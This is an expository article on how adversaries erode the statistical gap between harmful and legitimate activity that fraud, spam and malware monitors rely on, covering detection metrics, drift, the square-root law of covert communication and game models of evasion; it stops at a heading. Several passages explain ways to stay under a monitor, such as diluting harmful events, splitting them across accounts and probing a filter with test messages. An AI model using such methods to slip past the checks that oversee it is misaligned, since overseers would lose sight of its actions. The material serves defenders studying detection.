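# Signal separability decay: how adversaries make harmful activity harder to tell from legitimate activity

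## What detection signals are and how they lose value

Signal separability decay is the gradual shrinking of the difference between harmful and legitimate activity in the data that a monitoring system observes. Banks, e-mail providers, antivirus companies and social networks all run such systems, which depend on that difference to detect harmful activity. For example, spam contains certain words, and malicious programs call functions that ordinary programs rarely call. People who want to avoid detection change what they do, which removes some of the difference. How long a monitor stays worth running depends on how much of the difference disappears, how fast, and whether the defenders can restore it.

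"Signal separability decay" is not an established term. Researchers study the problem mainly as adversarial classification, adversarial drift or concept drift (the general machine-learning term for data whose statistical properties change over time). *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) gave the first formal statement of the problem, modelling detection as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Its main example was spam. Filters that weighed the words in a message worked well until spammers began to insert innocent words and break up the incriminating ones with punctuation. When the filters' designers adapted, the spammers switched to new tricks.

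### An example service

The calculations from here on use an invented service with 1,000,000 accounts. Of these, 1,000 are harmful (say their owners defraud other users) and 999,000 are legitimate. The base rate, meaning the share of all activity that is harmful, is 0.1%.

The service records how many messages each account sends per hour, when it is active, how its messages are worded and how old its payment card is. Each of these is a signal, which is anything observed about an activity that helps show whether it is harmful. A detector is a rule or model that combines the signals into a single suspicion score and flags every account whose score passes a chosen threshold.

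Suppose the detector's present threshold flags 750 of the harmful accounts and 9,990 of the legitimate ones. Its recall, the share of harmful accounts that it flags, is 75%. Its false positive rate, the share of legitimate accounts that it flags, is 1%. Its precision, the share of flagged accounts that are harmful, is 750 out of 10,740, or about 7%. About thirteen in every fourteen alarms that a human reviews will therefore concern innocent people. Accuracy is useless here, since a detector that flagged nobody would be right about 99.9% of accounts. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) makes the same point with a base rate of 1%, at which a rule that never raises an alarm has an accuracy of 0.990.

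The service can choose a different threshold. A stricter one might flag 464 harmful and 999 legitimate accounts, which raises precision to 32% but misses more than half of the harmful accounts. A looser one might flag 912 harmful accounts and 49,950 legitimate ones. Plotting recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a name that goes back to radar engineers in the Second World War. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly drawn harmful account scores higher than a randomly drawn legitimate one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

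The figures above assume that each group's scores follow a bell curve, that the two curves are equally wide and that their means are three standard deviations apart. The AUROC is then about 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, but most of the people the detector sends to reviewers are still innocent. This is because the AUROC compares one harmful account with one legitimate account, and doesn't account for legitimate accounts outnumbering harmful ones by 999 to 1 on the service.

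The example also assumes that someone knows which accounts are harmful. In practice, the true labels come late and only for some cases. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) mentions card fraud, which a chargeback confirms only weeks after the payment, and lending, where the lender learns the outcome only for the applicants it accepted. Operators can estimate precision by reviewing the accounts they flagged, but to estimate recall they also need to know about the harmful accounts they missed.

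### Outdated detector, lost signal or changed base rate

A detector's alarms can get worse for three different reasons, and the remedy for one does not fix the others. People tend to describe all three by saying that the detector has stopped working.

A service might flag any account that sends more than 100 messages per hour, because legitimate accounts rarely send more than 20 and fraudsters send about 200. If the fraudsters work this out and drop to 60, the rule misses all of them, even though 60 is still well above the legitimate rate. The service can catch them again by retraining its detector on recent cases or lowering the threshold to 40. The detector was outdated, meaning that its threshold no longer fit the fraudsters' behavior, but messages per hour still separated the two kinds of activity.

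Now suppose that the fraudsters drop to 10 messages an hour. Any threshold low enough to catch them also catches a large share of ordinary users, and retraining a detector on messages per hour will not change that. The separability of a signal is how much its distributions for harmful and legitimate activity differ, regardless of the detector built on it. Here the two distributions have come to overlap, which is called separability loss, and the service needs a different signal. Sending fewer messages also hurts the fraudsters, because an account that sends a twentieth as many reaches far fewer victims. This manipulation cost is one reason why adversaries do not always make their activity fully match that of legitimate users.

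Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, call the extreme case "data nullification", a term they take from Kantchelian and colleagues (2013). The adversary learns so much about the legitimate training data that it can imitate legitimate samples perfectly. Retraining on the existing features then fails, and the defenders have to examine samples by hand and collect new kinds of data. In most real cases, only part of the separability is probably lost.

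Defenders' choice of detector affects both how easily attackers can evade it and whether the evasion can be noticed. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, compare a strict detector, which accepts only a narrow range of behaviour as legitimate, with a simple one that uses fewer features. The strict detector is harder to evade, but attacks that get past it fall in the middle of the legitimate data, where defenders can no longer pick them out. Attackers can evade the simple detector more easily while staying further from legitimate behaviour, so defenders can notice the change and retrain. The comparison uses a synthetic data set with two dimensions, so it shows how the trade-off can arise but not how often it matters in practice.

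A fall in the base rate of harmful accounts lowers precision even when the detector and the signal stay the same, without any new evasion. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 fraudsters leave for a rival service and that legitimate users replace them. The detector flags 75 of the remaining 100 harmful accounts and 9,999 legitimate ones. Recall is still 75% and the false positive rate is still 1%, but precision has fallen from 7% to 0.7%.

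The table compares these cases for the service's whole detector. The drop in recall to 20% where the fraudsters have adapted is hypothetical.

| Case | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Effect of retraining on the same signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 75% | 1% | 7% | None |
| Outdated detector | 20% | 1% | 2% | Recall returns to about 75% |
| Separability loss | 20% | 1% | 2% | Recall stays at about 20% |
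| Only 100 harmful accounts left | 75% | 1% | 0.7% | None |

An outdated detector and a lost signal can cause the same drop in measured performance, and telling them apart requires retraining the detector. If retraining restores performance, the signal is still there and the detector was outdated. Failed retraining is weaker evidence that the signal is gone, because too few fresh labels or a poor choice of model could also explain the failure.

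Precision falls sharply as the base rate falls, even when recall and the false positive rate stay the same. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) compares two cohorts with identical score distributions, where a classifier has 68% recall and a 4% false positive rate in both. Precision is 94.4% in the cohort where half of the cases are positive and 47.2% in the one where 5% are. Baygin and colleagues also hold recall and the false positive rate fixed, and show precision falling from 88.9% at a base rate of one half to 0.8% at one in a thousand, the base rate of the example service.

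The classic treatment in security is Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), which imagines a small computer installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day, about 20 of which come from intrusions. Even a detector with perfect recall would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false positive rate, a more believable recall of 70% would lower that share to 58%. Axelsson also doubted that staff would keep responding to a system with many false alarms. No experiments had tested this for intrusion detection, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most would lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings were false.

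Prati and de Faria express the distinction mathematically. Recall averages the detector's decisions over harmful cases only, and the false positive rate averages them over legitimate cases only, so neither formula includes the base rate. Precision does depend on the base rate, and so does accuracy, except in a special case. Common automatic drift alarms track the overall error rate, so a change in the base rate can set them off even when the detector has not gotten worse. On synthetic streams and four real data sets, they found that alarms based on the error rate raised excess false alarms when only the base rate changed, while a monitor that tracks recall and the false positive rate separately did not.

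Precision is the measure operators can observe most easily, but it can improve even while the signal is failing. Suppose the number of harmful accounts on the service grows to 10,000 and recall falls to 50%, while the false positive rate stays at 1%. The detector then flags 5,000 harmful and 9,900 legitimate accounts, so precision rises from 7% to 34%, even though the number of unflagged harmful accounts has risen from 250 to 5,000.

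Recall can also change when nobody changes their behaviour, because "harmful" usually covers several kinds of activity, and some are harder to detect than others. If half of the fraudsters send spam, of which the detector flags 90%, and half run slow confidence tricks, of which it flags 60%, recall is 75%. If the confidence tricksters grow to three-quarters of the total, recall falls to 67.5%. Prati and de Faria prove the equivalent result for the false positive rate when legitimate activity is a mixture. An operator who can measure recall separately for each kind of harm mostly avoids mistaking a change in the mix for a change in behaviour.

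### Adversarial and natural drift

The standard terms for concept drift only partly match these distinctions. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) defines concept drift as any change over time in the joint probability of the features (here, the signals) and the label (harmful or legitimate). *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) defines one type, "prior probability shift," as a change in the class proportions alone, which is the changed base rate above. But the standard terms don't distinguish an outdated detector from a lost signal. Both can result from a change in how the signals of harmful activity are distributed, and the difference depends on where the new distribution lies relative to the legitimate one.

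They also don't show whether adversaries caused the change. Adversarial drift is change in the data caused by people trying to avoid detection. Natural drift has other causes, such as new software or new habits among legitimate users. Sethi and Kantardzic list three features of adversarial drift: only the malicious class changes, the change depends on the detector in use, and its purpose is to defeat that detector. Dalvi and colleagues objected in 2004 that learning methods built for concept drift let the data change over time but did not let the change be "a function of the classifier itself". This dependence is the most important feature because installing a new detector changes what adversaries do next, so the speed at which the old detector decayed may not predict how long its replacement will last.

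Malicious activity can change for reasons other than evasion, even when legitimate activity stays the same. *Tracking Concept Drift in Malware Families* (Singh, Walenstein and Lakhotia, 2012) sorts changes in malware into natural evolution (bug fixes and new functions), environmental evolution (a new compiler or library alters the program file) and polymorphic evolution (malware writers disguise the program to escape detection). Only polymorphic evolution is adversarial in the sense used here, but any of the three may make a detector less accurate.

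Legitimate activity also changes, and this can make it overlap more with harmful activity. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (Michel, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers in computer networks alter their tactics because security teams track them, while new legitimate behaviour keeps appearing in the same traffic. If ordinary users of the example service start using tools that post on a schedule, regular timing no longer distinguishes the fraudsters, even though the fraudsters haven't changed their behaviour. How much this matters varies by field. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) cites a 2023 analysis of Android programs in which benign samples had very little to do with the loss of performance.

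The two kinds of drift can also affect different signals of the same activity. Singh and colleagues examined more than 3,500 samples from three malware families over five years. Malware authors commonly "pack" their programs, encrypting or compressing the code so that each copy has different bytes. Once the researchers had removed this layer, they found that the short instruction sequences underneath had hardly drifted, and a retrained classifier was barely more accurate than the original. For these families, packing disguised the malware, and a detector that could read the unpacked code had little need of retraining. Singh and colleagues caution that three families are a small sample.

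Keeping up with drift and withstanding deliberate evasion are also separate abilities. *REPLICANT* (2026), a study of malware detectors over three years of data, calls them "largely orthogonal" because none of the earlier defences it tested improved both. Regular retraining on new samples helped against drift, and training on disguised samples helped against evasion. Only a method that retrained on both kinds of sample did well against drift and evasion together. A detector's record against last year's ordinary changes is therefore poor evidence of how well it will withstand deliberate evasion.

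## Measuring separability at one moment

A detector's recall and false positive rate depend on both the signal and the detector. To measure how much the signal itself still differs between harmful and legitimate activity, an operator needs a measure that uses only the signal's distributions for the two. Total variation distance (TV) is the most direct one because it determines the lowest error any detector could achieve.

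### Total variation distance

Suppose some of the fraudsters on the example service have slowed down, and the service sorts its accounts into three bands by how many messages they send per hour.

| Messages per hour | Share of legitimate accounts | Share of harmful accounts | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| 6 to 20 | 25% | 30% | 25% |
| More than 20 | 5% | 60% | 5% |

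The last column shows how far the two distributions overlap in each band. The overlaps add up to 40%, and TV is what remains, 0.60. Another way to get the same number is to take the difference between the two shares in each band, ignoring its sign, and halve the total: (60 + 5 + 55)/2 = 60 percentage points. If P(x) is the probability that a legitimate account shows the value x and Q(x) is the probability that a harmful one does, then

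TV = ½ Σ |Q(x) − P(x)| = 1 − Σ min{P(x), Q(x)}.

TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no value in common.

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, derives the link between TV and error for human and AI-written text, but the argument works for any two distributions. Suppose that an account is equally likely to be harmful or legitimate before anyone looks at it, and that the detector knows both distributions exactly. The best guess for an account in a given band is the group with the larger share there. This guess is wrong whenever the account belongs to the other group, so the band adds half of the smaller share to the average error. Summing over all the bands gives

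smallest average error = ½ Σ min{P(x), Q(x)} = (1 − TV)/2.

For the table, the lowest possible average error is 20%. Flagging the upper two bands reaches it, because this rule misses 10% of harmful accounts and wrongly flags 30% of legitimate ones. Its recall of 90% minus its false positive rate of 30% is 60 points, the same as TV. In general, TV is the largest gap between recall and the false positive rate that any detector can reach on the signal. More training data or a better algorithm can bring a detector closer to that limit but not past it. An error of zero requires a TV of 1, which means that harmful and legitimate accounts never show the same value.

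The equal priors are a convention and are far from true on a real service. *Lower Bounds on Information Requirements for Causal Network Inference* (2021) gives the same identity for any prior, with each distribution weighted by how common its group is. At the example service's base rate of 0.1%, the smallest total error is Σ min{0.999 P(x), 0.001 Q(x)}. The harmful term is smaller in every band, so flagging nobody produces the fewest errors. Harmful accounts are 12 times as likely as legitimate ones to be in the top band (a likelihood ratio Q(x)/P(x) of 12), but an account there still has only a 1.2% chance of being harmful. Because TV doesn't depend on the base rate, it is a good measure of the signal but can't be used to judge whether the alarms are worth investigating.

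A TV figure also depends on which populations were sampled. Schnell argues that human writing has no single distribution, because a schoolchild in an exam and a scientist writing in a second language produce different prose, and that AI writing has none either. Accounts vary in the same way. A signal with a TV of 0.6 against all legitimate accounts might have a TV of only 0.3 against small businesses, and fraudsters could then imitate small businesses.

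### How TV limits AUROC

Recall can never exceed the false positive rate by more than TV, so the whole ROC curve lies on or below the line recall = false positive rate + TV. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turn this into a limit on the AUROC. The line starts at a height of TV, climbs with a slope of 1 and reaches a recall of 1 when the false positive rate is 1 − TV. The area above it is a triangle whose two short sides are both 1 − TV long. Subtracting that triangle from the unit square leaves

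AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = ½ + TV − TV²/2.

At a TV of 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.68, and an AUROC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55. A recall of 90% at a false positive rate of 1% needs a TV of at least 0.89. *Lower Bounds on Information Requirements for Causal Network Inference* cites an older bound, from J. H. Shapiro in 1999, that has the same form as the inequality but uses another measure of overlap.

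The bound is tight only when the ROC curve follows the line along its whole length. For that to happen, a share of harmful accounts equal to TV must show values that legitimate accounts never show, an equal share of legitimate accounts must show values that harmful accounts never show, and the remaining accounts in the two groups must be indistinguishable. Sadasivan and colleagues prove that for any distribution of human text someone could construct an AI distribution that reaches the bound. For any pair of distributions, a detector based on the likelihood ratio reaches the line at one threshold, where recall minus the false positive rate equals TV, but not always along the whole curve. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) states that this detector reaches the bound for any pair, which is true only at that threshold. In the table above,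 the best detector has an AUROC of 0.87, while the bound is 0.92.

The best detector's AUROC is also at least (1 + TV)/2, because its ROC curve can't dip below the straight lines that join the curve's best point to the bottom-left and top-right corners of the graph. For a TV of 0.6, the best AUROC is therefore between 0.80 and 0.92.

### KL divergence and d′

TV is awkward once there is more than one observation, because the TV for ten messages does not follow from the TV for one. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence handles this better. It is the average of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, taken over harmful activity:

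KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln(Q(x)/P(x)).

KL(Q‖P) measures how much evidence a harmful observation provides, on average, against the activity being legitimate. For the three bands it is 1.35. The order of P and Q matters, because averaging over legitimate activity instead gives KL(P‖Q), which is 1.19 here.

KL divergence adds up over independent observations, so ten supply ten times as much evidence as one. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) combines this property with Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), to put an upper bound on what a monitor can learn from a long series of observations. The paper also cites the Chernoff–Stein lemma, which is useful for planning. Under the lemma, if an operator holds the false positive rate at a fixed low level and collects n independent observations, the lowest achievable miss rate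 shrinks roughly as e^(−n·KL(P‖Q)).

A small KL divergence guarantees a small TV, but TV can also be small when KL divergence is large. For example, if one fraudster in a thousand pays with a card from a list that includes no legitimate customers, KL(Q‖P) is infinite, even though TV may be only 0.001. *The Quality of the Covariance Selection Through Detection Problem and AUC Bounds* (Khajavi and Kuh, 2016) maps which combinations of KL divergence and AUROC are possible for any detector. These combinations form a region rather than a line, so neither number determines the other.

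The sensitivity index d′ ("d-prime") describes a detector's scores. It is the distance between the mean scores of harmful and legitimate activity, in standard deviations. When both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, d′ determines everything else. Writing Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z,

TV = 2Φ(d′/2) − 1, KL = d′²/2, AUROC = Φ(d′/√2).

*The Relation Between Bayesian Fisher Information and Shannon Information* (2019) gives the AUROC formula in an equivalent form. d′ is useful because it can be converted into recall at any threshold an operator chooses. The conversion relies on the assumption that scores follow bell curves, which can be badly wrong in the tails.

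### Estimating separability from labelled cases

Operators don't know P and Q and have only samples from them. Comparing the samples directly fails when the data are rich. For example, if the service describes each account by its full message history, every history is unique. Two random samples of legitimate accounts would then have no history in common, and comparing them directly would give a TV of 1, even though they come from the same population.

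Sadasivan and colleagues faced this problem with text, where the number of possible passages is roughly the vocabulary size raised to the power of the passage length. They sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared the sequences of groups in web pages with those in the output of GPT-2, an early language model. Grouping makes the estimate feasible, but it ignores differences between words in the same group, so the true total variation distance may be higher.

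The usual way around the problem is to train a classifier. Since no classifier can have an average error below (1 − TV)/2, any classifier's error gives a lower bound:

TV ≥ 1 − 2 × average error.

*Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) shows that the bound falls short of the true TV by exactly twice the classifier's excess error over the best possible. If a classifier has a 25% error rate on a signal where the best possible is 20%, the bound is 0.5 and the true TV is 0.6.

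Sampling noise weakens the bound further. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) develops lower bounds that hold with a chosen level of confidence, by applying a cutoff to a classifier's scores and allowing for chance in the resulting counts. For a rough version of this calculation, suppose the service sets aside 500 harmful and 500 legitimate accounts that it did not use for training, and the classifier flags 400 of the harmful accounts and 100 of the legitimate ones. The estimated gap is 0.60, and the 95% lower bound is about 0.56. Weaker signals require more labelled accounts. A measured gap of 0.05 is not clearly above zero until the service has about 540 of each kind.

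The labels also have to be recent and represent all harmful accounts. If the service labels only the accounts its current detector flagged, the sample leaves out the fraudsters who blend in best. The estimate can then exceed the true TV, so it is no longer a lower bound.

A classifier gives no matching upper bound. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* treats the failure of many classifiers as a sign that the distributions are close, which is reasonable, but all of them may have missed the same pattern. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) addresses the harder problem of estimating the best achievable AUROC and balanced error rate. The balanced error rate is the average of the miss rate and the false positive rate, and its lowest possible value is (1 − TV)/2. Such estimates depend on knowing the probability that each case is harmful, which is hard to learn when an adversary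 has just changed tactics.

### What a small fall in AUROC can hide

The example service started with a d′ of 3. The table shows the effect of changing d′ while keeping the bell curves equally wide and the false positive rate at 0.1%, so the service flags 999 legitimate accounts in each case. This rate puts the threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the legitimate mean, so recall is Φ(d′ − 3.09).

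| d′ | TV | AUROC | Harmful accounts flagged (of 1,000) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.998 | 819 | 82% | 45% |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.983 | 464 | 46% | 32% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.921 | 138 | 14% | 12% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.760 | 18 | 2% | 2% |

When d′ falls from 3 to 2, the detector loses 70% of its detections at the service's false positive rate, but the AUROC drops only from 0.983 to 0.921, which many people would still call excellent. The AUROC falls so little because it averages recall over all false positive rates, while the service can tolerate only very low ones. To still catch 464 harmful accounts at a d′ of 2, the service would have to loosen the threshold until it flagged 18,281 legitimate accounts instead of 999.

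TV can mislead in the same way. It is 0.68 at a d′ of 2, but the threshold that achieves this gap flags 16% of legitimate accounts, or about 158,000 people.

Cárdenas and Baras (2006), in *Evaluation of Classifiers*, point out that it is hard to judge intuitively whether a false positive rate of 0.001 is much better than 0.005. They propose plotting recall against the share of alarms that are false, rather than against the false positive rate, with a separate curve for each plausible base rate because operators seldom know the true one.

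The numbers in the table also depend heavily on the assumption that the two curves are equally wide. With equal widths, an AUROC of 0.921 corresponds to a recall of 14%. With the same AUROC, recall is 51% if the harmful scores are twice as spread out as the legitimate ones, and 0.1% if they are half as spread out. Cárdenas and Baras warn that the first thing an attacker will do is violate the assumptions a classifier relies on. Fraudsters can easily violate this one by giving up only their most conspicuous behaviour, which removes the upper tail of their scores, the part that the service was catching.

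Measuring recall at the threshold in use is therefore safer than estimating it from the AUROC or d′. This requires data on many legitimate accounts, since at a false positive rate of 0.1% an operator needs 10,000 of them to see about ten false alarms.

### Combining observations

Operators rarely have to judge an account on a single event. Suppose a service scores each message, harmful messages score one standard deviation higher on average than legitimate ones (a d′ of 1), and the scores of an account's messages vary independently. After n messages, the gap between the average harmful and legitimate totals is n times as large, but the standard deviation of the totals is only √n times as large because the random variations partly cancel. The d′ of the total is therefore √n times the d′ of one message. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the service catches 2% of fraudsters after one message,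 14% after four, 46% after nine and 82% after sixteen.

If the fraudsters halve the d′ of each message, the service needs four times as many messages to reach the same combined d′, or 36 instead of nine. If they also send messages half as often, collecting that many takes eight times as long, and the fraud continues in the meantime.

The combined d′ of independent signals is the square root of the sum of their squared d′ values. For example, three signals with d′ values of 2, 1.5 and 1 have a combined d′ of √(4 + 2.25 + 1), or about 2.7.

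Chakraborty and colleagues prove a version of this that does not need bell curves. They were responding to the argument that a small TV makes AI-written text undetectable, and their answer was to collect more of it. If one passage has a TV of δ, then a number of independent passages on the order of

(1/δ²) · ln(1/(1 − A))

lets the best detector reach an AUROC of A. The proof relies on counting. A TV of δ means that there is some set of values which harmful observations hit more often than legitimate ones by a margin of δ. The detector counts how many of the n observations fall into that set and puts its cutoff halfway between the two expected counts. By a standard inequality (the Chernoff bound), each kind of error then has a probability of at most e^(−nδ²/2), so the TV of the whole series is at least 1 − 2e^(−nδ²/2), which approaches 1 quickly as n grows.

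For a δ of 0.1 and a target AUROC of 0.99, the formula at the end of Chakraborty and colleagues' proof gives about 530 observations. That is somewhat too few to guarantee the target, because the proof assumes the detector always reaches the upper bound on the AUROC. Using the lower bound, (1 + TV)/2, gives about 920 observations, and the number still grows as 1/δ². The proof shows that this order of samples is enough, although the theorem describes it as the number "we require". Many signals need far fewer.

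*The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) shows that, with equal priors, the Hellinger divergence, 1 − Σ √(P(x)Q(x)), determines the minimum number of events needed, up to a constant factor. Two signals with the same TV can have very different Hellinger divergences. For example, suppose two signals each have a TV of 0.1 per event. If scores follow a bell curve and harmful events score slightly higher on average, reaching an AUROC of 0.99 takes about 170 events. If instead one harmful event in ten leaves a trace that legitimate events never leave, it takes 38. As the TV per event, δ, shrinks, the number needed grows as 1/δ² for the shift in scores but only as 1/δ for the trace.

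Pensia and colleagues also show that when one group is rare, the number of events needed to tell the groups apart depends on which group leaves the trace. If only fraudsters leave it, in one event out of ten, a single trace identifies a fraudster, and 22 events are enough to catch 90% of them with no false alarms. If only legitimate users leave the trace (a reply from an old contact, say) at the same rate, the service has to flag accounts that lack it, and must watch 66 events to wrongly flag fewer than one legitimate account in a thousand. In their formula the extra factor is the logarithm of 1 over the base rate, so the rarer the harm, the larger the advantage of a signal that only harmful activity produces.

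All of these results assume that events are independent, but real events often aren't. An account's messages come from one person with consistent habits, and a legitimate user who writes oddly once will probably do so again. If every pair of an account's message scores has a correlation of r, the combined d′ is d′ × √(n/(1 + (n − 1)r)), which can never exceed d′/√r. With a d′ of 1 and a correlation of 0.1, nine messages give a combined d′ of 2.2 instead of 3, and a hundred give 3.0 instead of 10. The ceiling is 3.16, so the service can't catch more than about 53% of the fraudsters at a false positive rate of 0.1%, however many messages it scores. Schnell makes the general point that a longer text can't make the best detector worse, but that the error need not approach zero as the text grows.

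A second theorem, for dependent samples, divides the samples into groups that are independent of each other. The number of samples needed for detection rises with the size of the groups and the strength of the dependence inside them. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude from this theorem that detection remains possible for any δ above zero. Their proof does not support this conclusion when all of an account's events belong to one group. In that case it works only if the dependence parameter is below about half of δ, which is a demanding condition when the signal is weak.

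Their experiments do show that more text helps. The AUROC of OpenAI's detectors for AI text rose from around 50% to around 90% as the passages got longer, and it still rose with length after the researchers paraphrased the text. In another test, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 73% to 97% when it judged two passages from the same source instead of one. That jump is too big to come from the extra evidence alone. If 73% had been the best possible result for one passage, two independent passages could have given at most 96%, and the bell-curve formula predicts 81%. The one-passage classifier must have been well short of the best possible, and part of the improvement probably came from how the researchers trained the two-passage version.

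### The square-root law

Adversaries can respond to long observation by diluting their harmful activity with innocent activity. Suppose a harmful event scores one standard deviation higher on average than an innocent one, and the service adds up the scores of all n events on an account, of which k are harmful. The d′ of the total is then k/√n. A fraudster can commit √n harmful events and keep d′ at 1, where the service catches only 2% of such accounts. That allows 10 harmful events in the first 100, 100 in the first 10,000 and 1,000 in the first 1,000,000. The number of harmful events keeps growing, but their share of the account's activity falls from 10% to 0.1%.

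Bash and colleagues proved the rigorous version of this for radio. A sender, Alice, wants to transmit to Bob without a warden, Willie, noticing the transmission. In n uses of the channel, she can reliably send on the order of √n bits while keeping the sum of Willie's false alarm and miss rates as close as she likes to 1, the value for blind guessing. The limit arises because the KL divergence per use grows with the square of her signal's power. The total over n uses grows with n times the squared power, so she must reduce her power in proportion to 1/√n to keep it constant. If the number of bits she sends grows faster than √n, then as n grows either Willie detects her almost surely or Bob can't decode the message.

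The theorem assumes that both receivers have Gaussian noise and that Alice and Bob share a long enough secret codebook. Willie knows the distribution of his own noise and everything about Alice's method except the codebook. To reach the full √n, Alice must also know a lower bound on Willie's noise level. Applying the law to accounts is an analogy in which legitimate activity is the noise and harmful actions are the bits. A fraudster usually knows less than Alice about what the monitor sees, and most monitors know much less than Willie about what normal activity looks like.

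Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, work out the constant in front of √n. In their setup, Willie first subtracts everything in the signal that he can predict from public information, and the amount Alice can hide is proportional to the variance that remains. This suggests that if a monitor improves its model of legitimate behaviour enough to halve the unexplained variation, it also halves the harmful activity that can be hidden in it, although that amount still grows as √n.

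Their result requires Willie to know how large the remaining variance is. They list situations where the law does not apply and Alice can hide more, including lasting uncertainty about the background noise, jammers that add noise, and a secret choice of when to transmit. In some of these she can send at a constant rate, so the total grows in proportion to n. Monitors often face lasting uncertainty about the background because legitimate behaviour drifts. If the example service knows the normal level of some behaviour only to within 1%, a fraudster who adds 1% stays inside that margin no matter how many events the service collects.

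Splitting the activity across accounts gets around the law without any such uncertainty, as long as the service judges each account separately. One account with 1,000,000 events can hide about 1,000 harmful ones. A hundred accounts with 10,000 events each can hide about 100 apiece, or 10,000 in total, and the total grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Splitting also keeps n small for each account, so the service may never collect as many observations as Chakraborty and colleagues' theorem requires. If the service can work out that the hundred accounts have one owner, it can pool their events, which raises d′ from 1 per account to 10 combined.

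## Predicting how adversaries will change a signal

How far adversaries move a signal towards the legitimate distribution depends on what they gain by passing as legitimate, how much money or effort each change takes, and how the service reacts. Researchers study these choices with game models. Their experiments mostly simulate the adversary, so the results show what a rational opponent would do under assumptions about the money and effort required, and real fraudsters may behave differently.

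### The adaptation loop

Suppose the example service gives accounts points for suspicious features and blocks any account with 10 points or more. A fraudster loses an account with 12 points, opens another and tries something different. Rewording the messages would take off 3 points and cost $1 per account. Sending fewer messages would take off 5 points and lose $20 of income, and using a better stolen card would take off 4 points and cost $50. Any of these changes would bring the score below 10, so the fraudster chooses the cheapest and rewords the messages.

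The next batch of data then contains fraudulent accounts with ordinary wording. When the service retrains its detector, the detector gives fewer points for wording and more for the sending rate and the card, which puts the reworded accounts over the limit again. The fraudster then makes the next cheapest change, which is to send fewer messages. If this continues, signals fail in order of how cheaply fraudsters can shed the points they carry, so a strong signal may fail before a weak one.

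*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) proves a version of this for detectors that add up weighted features. If the features are continuous and the difficulty of a change is proportional to its size, the easiest way past the detector is to change only the feature with the highest weight relative to how hard it is to change. The adversary doesn't need to know the weights in advance, because it can learn something about them from whether each message is blocked or delivered.

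An experiment measured how much work this takes against two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled by hand. A simulated spammer began with a spam message that the filter blocked and a legitimate one that it let through. The spammer turned the legitimate message into the spam one step at a time, keeping each step only if the result still passed. It also tried to replace pairs of changes with single ones. When every word is equally hard to add or disguise, this procedure never needs more than twice the minimum number of changes. In the experiment, over half of the runs came within 17% of the minimum.

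With a vocabulary of only 1,000 common English words, the method needed a median of 12 word changes and about 10,000 test messages to disguise the spam from the maximum-entropy filter, and 34 changes and 25,000 test messages for the naive Bayes filter. These medians exclude the 16% to 28% of runs, depending on the filter, in which the method never found a feature to start from.

Ten thousand test messages is a lot for one person but probably not for a spammer with many accounts. In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, Li and Vorobeychik limit how many queries their simulated adversary can make, because each query means sending real e-mail. The filters in Lowd and Meek's experiment also stayed fixed while the spammer probed them. Lowd and Meek leave open whether what a spammer learns about a filter is still useful after the next retraining.

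### Decay without imitation

Separability can shrink even if fraudsters learn nothing, because enforcement leaves behind the accounts that look most like legitimate ones. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 harmful accounts are obvious and 500 are subtle, and that each month the detector catches 90% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. In the first month the service bans 550 accounts, for a recall of 55%. That leaves 50 obvious and 400 subtle accounts, and the same detector catches only 28% of them in the second month. By the third month its recall is 21%.

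This decline is partly a sign of success, since the service removed two-thirds of the harmful accounts in two months. It becomes a problem if newcomers replace the banned accounts and copy the accounts that survived. The total then returns to 1,000, almost all quiet, even though no individual fraudster has changed tactics. An operator can't distinguish these outcomes by recall alone and also needs an estimate of how many harmful accounts there are.

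Legitimate users can also weaken a signal by adopting the tools that fraudsters use. Suppose 80% of harmful accounts and 5% of legitimate ones post through automation software, which gives the signal a TV of 0.75. If the legitimate share rises to 40%, TV falls to 0.40, and a rule that flags automated accounts flags about 400,000 legitimate users instead of 50,000. This can happen however hard the signal would have been for fraudsters to fake.

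Most of the game-theoretic models let the adversary change the harmful distribution but hold the legitimate one fixed, so their forecasts cover only part of the decay an operator will see.

### The spam game

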